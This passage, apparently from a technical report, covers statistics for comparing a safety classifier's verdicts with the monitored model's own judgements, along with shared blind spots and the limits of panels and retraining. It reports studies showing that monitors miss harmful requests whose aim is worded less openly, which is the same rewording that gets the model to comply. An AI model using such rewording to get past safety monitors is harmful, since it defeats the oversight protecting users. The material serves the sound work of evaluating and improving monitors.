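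If the classifier flags the request and the model refuses, the user has received nothing harmful. If the classifier flags the request and the model complies, the operator still needs to check the answer, which might explain how to hide a sedative in meat or might suggest earplugs and a talk with the neighbour. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put harmful questions to five models and found many answers that were neither refusals nor flagged as harmful. In many of these, the model acknowledged the danger and explained how to stay safe.

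*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts answers into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Across 21 open models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests on one benchmark and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were below 1%. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but an operator can't use refusals as a stand-in for safe answers.

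Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had models answer from documents unrelated to the question, the models more often declined because they couldn't find the answer. In a log that records only "refused", these turns would count as judgements of harm.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used WildGuard to label 200 answers as refused or complied, and Llama Guard 3 to label the same answers as safe or unsafe. The study counted "safe" as "refused", and the labels matched on 93% of answers. The rule worked because the requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, so a model that complied usually produced something harmful. On ordinary traffic, where most answers are both compliant and safe, the same rule would make the two classifiers disagree on most turns.

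Both judges therefore need to answer the same question about the same text. They can be shown only the request and asked, "Does this request ask for something the policy forbids?" They can also be shown the request and the answer and asked, "Does this answer, read together with the request, contain something the policy forbids?" An operator can keep a separate table for each question. The primary model should judge answers in a fresh conversation, because models tend to be lenient towards text that appears as their own.

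Where the operator does log refusals, errors in the refusal label also enter the table. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 stock phrases against human labels on 200 answers, and the list missed 41 of 94 refusals. If a classifier had flagged those 41 requests, the table would have shown the model complying with 41 harmful requests it had actually refused, and compliance with harmful requests is the most alarming result an operator can get. A small model trained to recognise refusals did much better, agreeing with the human labels about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other.

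### Four measures of agreement

Let a be the number of turns that both judges call safe, b the number that only the classifier flags, c the number that only the primary model flags, and d the number that both flag. The total is n. Raw agreement is the share of turns with matching verdicts:

p_o = (a + d) / n

Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each one flags. If the classifier flags a share p₁ of turns and the primary model a share p₂, then

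p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

*HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models and people on questions about images, explains that kappa is 1 when the two patterns are identical, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often.

Agreement on unsafe cases leaves out the turns that both judges call safe:

2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement is the share of all unsafe verdicts, from either judge, that the other judge matched. It has the same formula as the F1 score, with one judge's verdicts used as the correct labels.

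Gwet's AC1 has the same structure as kappa but estimates chance agreement from the average flag rate, π = (p₁ + p₂) / 2:

AC1 = (p_o − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

The table shows all four measures for two invented sets of 1,000 turns. The judges disagree on 40 turns in each set, and the sets differ only in the number of unsafe turns.

| | Few unsafe turns | Half unsafe turns |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to both | 940 | 480 |
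| Unsafe to both | 20 | 480 |
| Flagged by the classifier alone | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged by the primary model alone | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement on unsafe cases | 50% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

In the first set, each judge flags 4% of turns, so chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.923. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. In the second set, each judge flags half the turns, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92.

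Statisticians often call the first result a paradox because kappa falls even though the judges rarely disagree. For this reason, *Whose Safety?* (2026), which had two models label research papers, reports AC1 alongside kappa. AC1 can also be calculated when every item has the same label, a case in which kappa is undefined.

For a safety monitor, though, the low kappa is useful. Suppose the operator replaces the classifier in the first set with one that never flags anything. It matches the primary model on the 960 turns that the primary model calls safe, so raw agreement is still 96% and AC1 is still 0.96, but kappa and agreement on unsafe cases both fall to 0. AC1 describes how often the judges match across all traffic, but when flags are rare, it is nearly the same for a working classifier and a useless one.

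Kappa and agreement on unsafe cases are also close in the first set, at 0.48 and 0.50. As the number of turns that both judges label safe grows, kappa approaches the agreement on unsafe cases, 2d / (2d + b + c). An operator can therefore read kappa on live traffic roughly as the share of unsafe verdicts that the other judge matched.

Many papers call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On that scale, the same 40 disagreements count as moderate agreement in one set and almost perfect agreement in the other. An operator should publish the four counts alongside any summary figure, since readers can compute the other summary figures from them.

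### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

A verdict discards most of the information in a score. The classifier may give 0.79 and 0.02 to two turns and pass both. If the primary model also supplies a rating, say from 0 to 10, the operator can compare the two rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, even though the scales differ. With no tied scores, it is

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

where D is the difference between a turn's rank in one list and its rank in the other.

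Suppose the classifier gives five turns scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, and the primary model rates them 9, 8, 6, 2 and 0. Both put the turns in the same order, so ρ is 1. But with a classifier threshold of 0.8 and a rating threshold of 5, the classifier flags one turn and the primary model flags three. Raw agreement is 60% and kappa is 0.29. The disagreement comes only from the thresholds, so the operator can fix it by moving one of them.

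*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between kappa and rank correlation. A model and two human annotators rated 50 answers to sensitive requests on criteria such as whether the answer refused and whether it referred the user to outside help. Kappa between the model and the two annotators was 0.57 and 0.61, while the overall rank correlations were at least 0.90. Some answers came from a plain prompt and others from one designed to produce more supportive refusals, and the resulting spread in quality probably made a high rank correlation easier to reach.

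In live traffic, most turns are plainly harmless, so a correlation over all of them mostly measures whether the judges put harmless turns in the same order. The primary model may also rate hundreds of turns 0, leaving them tied. A more useful check is to take the 1% of turns each judge scores highest and count how many appear in both lists.

### How closely safety judges agree

More published evidence is available on agreement between separate safety judges than on agreement between a classifier and a monitored model. Two judges built for the same job often disagree, which still gives an operator some idea of what to expect when comparing a classifier with the model it watches.

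Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma on the answers to their harmful questions. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. They also had a model check whether each answer contained the correct information, which for a harmful question is the information the user should not get. This accuracy check agreed with WildGuard about as well as Llama Guard did, with a kappa of 0.67.

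Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six general-purpose language models judge the same answers in six languages. One group of questions asked for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as whether to grant someone a loan. Google's Gemma agreed with the other judges on whether these answers were safe 85% of the time on average, but its average kappa was 0.02. The other five judges had average kappas between 0.05 and 0.10. For questions about violence, crime and self-harm, average kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

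The 85% figure obscures a split between one judge and the other five. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated answers unsafe and matched the other judges only 45% of the time. The published averages imply that the other five agreed on about 93% of answers, mainly because they called nearly everything safe. Their low kappas show that they rarely flagged the same answers as unsafe.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret on its own, even when it is high. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three classifiers matched Qwen3Guard on 85% to 91% of 467 answers to harmful requests. Without the flag rates, a reader can't tell how much of that agreement would arise by chance.

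Judge models agree more on whether a model refused than on whether its answer was harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, from the Llama and Qwen families, label all the answers. On refusals of harmless requests, kappa was 0.85, and the resulting refusal rates for the 21 models correlated at 0.99. The rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, harmful compliance was 0.11% by one judge's labels and 1.12% by the other's. Many models had rates close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate, but a tenfold difference would matter to anyone choosing a model. The disputed answers tended to include partial disclaimers or indirect help.

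Agreement between human raters provides a reference point for these figures. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, studied language models' answers to users who showed signs of psychosis. They adapted 16 messages from published case descriptions, collected answers from four models, and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Two people rated all 64 answers on every criterion, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then resolved their disagreements to create a consensus set.

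Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with that consensus at 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges to Gemini didn't improve agreement. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether the answer failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether the answer embellished the user's delusion.

Clinicians helped write the criteria and guided the raters, but the raters had no clinical training, so this is not quite agreement with clinicians. The 448 judgements come from only 16 messages, which makes the figures less certain than if each judgement were of a different message.

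### When neither judge is wrong

A difference in thresholds alone can produce a low kappa. Suppose the primary model flags 20 of 1,000 turns, and the classifier flags the same 20 plus 40 more that it scores as borderline. Raw agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.48, the same as when each judge flagged 20 turns that the other passed. But here the judges may rank every turn identically and differ only because the classifier's threshold is stricter.

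*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case. In it, Qwen3Guard classified 4,531 of 49,620 answers from Karnak, an Arabic language model, as unsafe and another 5,292 as controversial. The flag rate is 19.8% if controversial answers count as unsafe (the strict setting) and 9.1% if they count as safe (the loose setting). From those counts, kappa between the two settings works out at 0.58. They therefore agree less well than Llama Guard and WildGuard did, even though both use the same labels from the same classifier.

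McNemar's test can show whether one judge is stricter than the other. It ignores the turns on which the judges agree and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if both judges were equally strict. The value is 0 when 40 disagreements split evenly between the two directions, and 40 when all 40 go in one direction.

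*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied the test to two classifiers that judged whether models' written reasoning was faithful. They agreed on 73% of 10,276 cases, with a kappa of 0.28. The disagreements were most one-sided in the 2,034 cases that tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Kappa there was 0.06, and the published figures imply that all but about two of some 885 disagreements ran in the same direction. One classifier evidently used a broader definition of faithfulness. The study is about reasoning, not safety, but if a safety log showed the same pattern, it would make sense to check the definitions before looking for mistakes.

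Judges also disagree because their policies are worded differently, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists conflicting policies as one of two main weaknesses of existing classifiers. Similar overall flag rates can hide these disagreements. In tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Llama Guard flagged 14% of all answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. But ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2% of answers about fraud, compared with 15% for Llama Guard and 16% for WildGuard. On chemical weapons it flagged 33%, more than either of the others. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and none of them clearly includes fraud.

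Judges given the same instructions can interpret them differently. The instructions in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage, as an example of unsafe content. Haiku applied this example broadly, and the other judges mostly didn't. A majority vote would have overruled Haiku, although its reading was arguably closer to the written instructions.

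Judges can also differ because they see different parts of the conversation. Suppose a user mentions the neighbour's barking dog in the first turn and asks in the fifth, "How much for a 20-kilo dog?" To a classifier that reads only the latest exchange, this looks like an ordinary question about medication, but the primary model also has the earlier mention of the neighbour's dog. The classifier may also flag advice that is appropriate for a veterinary clinic if only the primary model receives the operator's instructions saying that it serves one.

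An operator can work through these causes in order, first giving both judges the same conversation and instructions, then adding worked examples for the vague terms in their shared policy, and finally adjusting the thresholds until both judges flag the same share of turns. The remaining disagreements are the most likely to be real errors, though only correct labels can confirm them. In *SalamahBench*, PolyGuard flagged just 0.8% of Karnak's answers and, judged against human labels, caught only 6.7% of the unsafe answers. Without those labels, the low flag rate could have been attributed to a lenient policy.

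### Turns from the same conversation

Standard formulas for the uncertainty of kappa assume that turns are independent, but turns in one conversation share a user, a topic and often a cause of disagreement. If a classifier is triggered by the word "sedate", it may flag ten turns in a row about a dog's operation, and the log will show ten disagreements that all come from that one word.

The effect can be large. In the invented set with few unsafe turns, treating all 1,000 turns as independent gives kappa a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.62. It is already wide because only 60 turns received a flag from either judge. Now suppose the turns come from 100 conversations of ten turns each. A common approximation, the design effect, is

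1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of turns per conversation and r measures how alike turns from the same conversation are. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 turns then carry about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.21 to 0.74.

A cluster bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of r. The operator draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the turns of each conversation together. The operator then computes kappa on that sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the kappa values gives the interval. Abdelnasser and colleagues similarly resampled prompts 20,000 times, keeping together the six versions of each prompt, which were in different varieties of Arabic. For chat logs in which some users account for many conversations, resampling users is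 safer.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable when nearly all the flags come from a handful of conversations, because each resample's result then depends on how often it includes those few. The number of conversations that contain flags is therefore worth reporting next to the interval.

### Which turns people should read

Human reviewers can read only a small part of the traffic, and the turns where the two verdicts disagree are the obvious place to start. Turns where the classifier flags an answer that the primary model rated safe are the most urgent, since the user may already have received something harmful. Turns that the primary model refused and the classifier passed can wait, because the problem there is more likely to be an unnecessary refusal.

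Scores help order the turns within each group. If the classifier scores a turn 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80 and the primary model's score falls just short of its own threshold, the two verdicts barely differ. A turn that one scores near the top and the other near the bottom is more likely to reveal a real mistake or missing context. Cases near the threshold still help the operator decide where to set it.

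Reviewing only the disagreements would leave the shared verdicts unchecked. When Abdelnasser and colleagues built their benchmark, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judge each prompt and sent the disagreements to a person. A further human check covered the combined set, including prompts on which the models had agreed. An operator can't have people check all live traffic, but they can check a sample. In the invented set with few unsafe turns, reviewers could read all 40 disagreements, all 20 turns that both judges flagged, and a random 94 of the 940 that both passed. Each harmful turn found in that sample would represent about ten among the 940.

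Reviewers should see the policy and as much of the conversation as the better-informed judge saw, but not the verdicts, which could sway them. Barmina and colleagues hid the model's scores and the other annotator's ratings from each annotator. It also helps to record why the judges differed as well as who was right. A mistaken classifier may need retraining, a vague policy needs rewriting, and a classifier that never saw the first turn needs to be given more of the conversation.

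## Errors that both models share

When both models judge a turn safe, an operator will normally take no further action. Both may be right, or both may have missed the same harm, and the log looks the same either way. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the traffic is safe.

Models can agree with each other more closely than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed students' mistakes in 100 items from maths tutoring dialogues. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models in groups of three and found that many of a group's high-risk errors were unanimous.

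### How often two judges miss the same harm

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls it false agreement when both judges accept something that is wrong. The paper covers false statements, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful turns.

Let p₁ be the share of harmful turns that one judge passes as safe, and p₂ the share that the other passes. Each is 1 minus that judge's recall. If the two judges' errors were independent, both would pass a share p₁p₂ of the harmful turns. Any excess over that product is the covariance of their errors. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation ρ. Rearranging gives the rate of false agreement:

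FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The two judges can't both miss a turn more often than the better judge misses one, so FA is never larger than min(p₁, p₂).

Suppose one judge misses 10% of harmful turns and the other misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both judges miss 0.5% of harmful turns. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.30 and 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218, or about 2.0 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The total can't exceed 5%, which it reaches when the first judge also misses every harmful turn that the second misses.

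| Correlation of errors | Harmful turns missed by both | Better judge's misses that the other flags | Raw agreement on harmful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 90% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% | 95% |

Raw agreement on the harmful turns rises from 86% to 95% as the judges' errors become more correlated, even though neither judge becomes more accurate. The number of harmful turns missed by both judges increases tenfold.

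### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They turned five datasets into true or false claims covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review was positive. They obtained two verdicts on every claim from each model. One was the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the claim was true, and the other came from a linear probe on its final layer.

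The models accepted too many claims in their answers. At the normal thresholds, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims in its answers as its probe did. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes.

Most of the improvement came from the product p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes made fewer errors, but their errors were at least as correlated (ρ = 0.28, against 0.25 for the answers). The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without such training. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

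Choosing a classifier from a different model family did little to reduce false agreement in this study. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of probe, the correlation also fell, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate than average, which hid part of the benefit, but leaving them out still gave an improvement of a percentage point at most. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair is far more informative than checking who made each model.

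Earlier studies help explain why using a model from a different family offers so little protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Stanford's HELM leaderboard (33% with random choice) and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's (13% with random choice). Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

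Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models using a different measure. Their measure resembles kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

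Multiple-choice questions at least let two mistaken models choose different wrong answers. With a verdict of safe or unsafe, two mistaken judges always match.

None of these percentages applies directly to safety monitoring. The right safety verdict depends on a policy and on the rest of the conversation, whereas a claim about which country a city is in has a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues also had the models judge fixed claims that neither model in a pair had written, and they warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's answers.

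### A minimum that needs no labels

To calculate p₁, p₂ and ρ, an operator needs to know which turns were harmful. Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to find a minimum for false agreement without that information. They paired each claim with its opposite (for instance, that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72) and gave the two claims to each judge separately. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

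The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens. Suppose two judges see 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In at least some of the other 4, a judge has accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Without the labels, this looks the same as a correct verdict.

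With adjusted thresholds, the lower bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For the main type of probe, the range was 5% to 77%. No comparable method can give a useful upper bound, because swapping which claim in a pair is true turns correct agreement into a shared error without changing either judge's verdicts.

A safety version of the test could ask each judge both whether an answer breaks the policy and whether it complies. A language model might answer yes to both. A classifier that produces a single score can't contradict itself like this, so for any pair that includes one, the lower bound on shared errors would be zero, however many errors the two judges actually shared.

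The floor also doesn't identify the shared errors that leave no contradiction. To find those, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to its threshold. Among the tenth of claims nearest the threshold, 23% were shared errors, compared with 10% in a random sample. If that pattern holds for safety verdicts, an operator could use part of the review time for turns that one judge only narrowly passed. The operator would still need a random sample, because both judges can be confident and wrong about the same turn.

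### Recall on the requests the model answers

In live monitoring, the serious shared error occurs when the primary model answers a harmful request and the classifier passes it. Flagging a request the model would have refused adds little protection, yet benchmarks usually count it the same as flagging one the model would have answered. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately for these two kinds of request.

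Karne sent 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, eight times each. In their original wording, only 60 of the requests got the harmful help in at least one of the eight responses. Recall on ordinary benchmarks like these therefore mostly measures how well a monitor catches requests that the model already declines.

Karne also used a language model to write versions of each request that asked for the same thing but varied in how openly they stated the aim. Other models checked every version, and two people checked a sample, to confirm that the underlying request hadn't changed. Gemma answered 12 of the requests in the most open wording and 340 in the least open.

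Karne then tested four text classifiers and three monitors that read Gemma's activations. Each used a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table gives the results for the least open wording, where Gemma refused 307 requests and answered 340. The last column gives the correlation from the false-agreement formula, calculated from Karne's figures by counting each answer as an error by Gemma and each missed request as an error by the monitor.

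| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio | Correlation with Gemma's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 0.46 |
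| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 0.49 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. The ratio of the two shares ranged from 1.1 to 6.4, but it partly reflects how little a monitor catches overall. Llama Guard 3 had the highest ratio mainly because it caught almost none of the answered requests. The three monitors that read Gemma's activations shared the most errors with Gemma, as measured by correlation.

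Those activations explain much of the overlap. Karne measured how strongly they indicated harm, on a scale based on harmless prompts. Refused requests averaged 3.1 and answered ones 1.2. Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, used a threshold of 2.1. It passed most of the answered requests because Gemma's activations indicated less harm for them.

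A probe can therefore complement a separate classifier, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe did, and still share the primary model's blind spots. But Karne's probes were much simpler than a production system and were trained on only 3,000 prompts.

Gemma seems to have answered harmful requests as well as milder ones that a monitor could reasonably pass. Karne looked at the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the most open wording but answered in a less open one. For 297 of them, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judging it against the original request. Human annotators gave even higher rates of harm. The pattern also held in each of eight categories of harm when the four text classifiers were combined, although requests within a category can differ in severity.

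An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations suggests that the classifier relied on how requests were worded. Karne shifted the activations towards those typical of openly worded requests without changing the text, and the share of answered requests that the classifier flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated only from harmless prompts raised it to 96%, so the classifier seems to treat open wording as a sign of harm. Karne tried this on only one classifier.

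The gap remained at a looser threshold. With a false positive rate of 10%, the four text classifiers had an average ratio of 1.7. With Qwen3 32B as the primary model, their ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.4, so the best classifier had almost no gap. All the requests were single messages in English, so longer conversations weren't tested.

An operator can run this test on their own system by sending labelled harmful requests to the primary model several times, keeping the ones it answers, and counting how many of those the classifier flags at its production threshold. The recall estimate is less certain when the model answers fewer requests. With 60 answered requests and a recall of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 percentage points in each direction.

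### Adding more monitors

If each monitor misses different requests, running several should catch more. Karne tested every pair of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was less open. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108 when a flag from either monitor counted.

That pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. Loosening the threshold of gpt-oss-safeguard alone to the same false positive rate cut its misses to 116, so most of the improvement came from allowing more false alarms. When Karne held each pair to a total false positive rate of 1%, the best one missed 163, about the same as the best single monitor. All seven together missed 184.

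Shared errors explain only part of this result. If the best pair's misses had been independent, it would have missed about 149 requests instead of 163. The stricter threshold that each monitor needed to limit total false alarms had a larger effect. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, WildGuard missed 221 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 238.

Averaging the two monitors' rankings worked better for that pair and cut the misses to 133. Among the 21 pairs, this was the only combination that beat the best single monitor. Averaging lets a high ranking from one monitor make up for a low ranking from the other, but neither monitor can raise an alarm alone. It made every pair with Llama Guard 3 worse, because that model's poor rankings diluted the better monitor's.

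Larger panels also add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. At that correlation, even a very large panel would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent votes.

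The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. People had also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views. People can disagree in the same way about safety labels for borderline conversations.

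### Retraining the classifier

Karne had more success retraining one classifier than combining several. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The test measured recall on the 105 held-out requests that Gemma answered in the least open wording, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

| Training data | Recall, answered requests | False positives, indirectly worded harmless requests | False positives, harmless requests with alarming words |
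|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the classifier also learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests with the same range of wordings corrected most of this problem but lowered recall from 98% to 89%, still far above the original 24%.

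The retrained classifier remained too sensitive to alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. Karne added a public collection of safe requests that resemble harmful ones, but this barely reduced these false alarms, and it eliminated the improvement on 24 other sets of harmful requests. A more careful version used harmless requests containing alarming words in all three wordings, and penalised the classifier for departing from its original verdicts on harmless text. This cut these false alarms to 4.8% and kept recall at 88%.

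The 89% probably overstates how much an operator would gain on live traffic. The test requests came from the same benchmarks as the training requests, and the same process reworded both. On the 24 outside sets, average recall rose from 44% to 55%, but those figures cover all harmful requests, including those the primary model would refuse.

### What a second model still adds

A second judge is less useful when its errors correlate with the first model's, but it still helps. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 55% of the least openly worded requests that Gemma answered, with a false alarm on one in every 100 harmless prompts. However, its scores were unstable near the threshold, so Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

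A second model can also help find errors when no labels are available. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how surprising another model found the answer. The second model reads the question and the answer, assigning a probability to each token of the answer as it goes. The measure is

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

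where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the second model's probability for token t, given everything before it. A high value means that the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer. The second model doesn't have to generate any text, so the check is fairly cheap.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be much larger. When Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 3 7B's answers, AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct did little better than chance on MMLU.

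The signal fails when both models have the same gaps in their knowledge. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, Qwen's surprise at Mistral 7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions, and Gorbett and Jana suggest they probably shared many gaps.

The strong result for Qwen and OLMo is compatible with the finding that a different model family hardly reduces false agreement. A second model improves AUROC by exposing errors that it doesn't share, while false agreement counts only the errors that remain hidden.

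Gorbett and Jana tested surprise on questions with correct answers, and surprise does not measure harm. A second model that has read the request might find a harmful answer predictable. An operator would need to test the signal on harmful answers before using it for safety, and even then it would work best as an extra reason to review a turn.

More direct evidence comes from classifiers tested on a policy they weren't trained on. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained a probe on examples labelled under the operator's own policy and used it to recover violations that an existing classifier had missed. The probe raised recall on a newly added part of the policy in all four combinations of classifier and dataset. But it clearly recovered more of the misses under the new part than under the old parts in only one combination, so most of the benefit may have come from correcting mistakes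 unrelated to the policy change.

Judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) sorted the output of several moderation agents by whether their conclusions matched and their justifications were similar. Two agents might both pass a post, one because it classifies the post as a joke and the other because it finds no target. On the study's test set, this method was better at identifying posts that divided human annotators than methods that used only verdicts or the amount of disagreement. An operator could use it to choose which shared safe verdicts people should review. However, it measures how contested a case is, so a harmful answer that every judge misinterprets in the same way would still pass.

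## What a change in agreement over time can mean

Suppose the primary model and the safety classifier gave the same verdict on 96% of turns in March and 91% in June. One of them may have got worse, or both may be working as before while users ask about different things. Steady or rising agreement doesn't show that both are working well either, because they will agree more often if they start missing the same harm.

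### Turns and weeks

Agreement can change across the turns of one conversation or across weeks of traffic. During a conversation, both models normally keep the same weights, policy and threshold, and only their input grows. Over weeks, the operator may replace either model, rewrite the policy or move the threshold, and the users change too.

Overall agreement can fall because the mix of traffic has changed, even if agreement at each stage of a conversation stays the same. Suppose agreement is 96% in the first twenty turns of a conversation and 88% after that. If users begin to hold longer conversations, so that late turns grow from 10% to 30% of traffic, overall agreement falls from 95.2% to 93.6%.

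Comparing the first turn of every conversation with the fiftieth turn of the few that get that far can also mislead, because the people in long conversations may ask about different things than other users. To measure the effect of conversation length, an operator should follow the same long conversations from start to finish.

### When only the traffic changes

Take two judges that each flag 80% of harmful turns and 2% of harmless ones, with independent errors once we know whether a turn is harmful. On a harmful turn, both flag it 64% of the time and both miss it 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of harmful turns. On harmless turns they agree 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of the time. If h is the harmful share of traffic, raw agreement is

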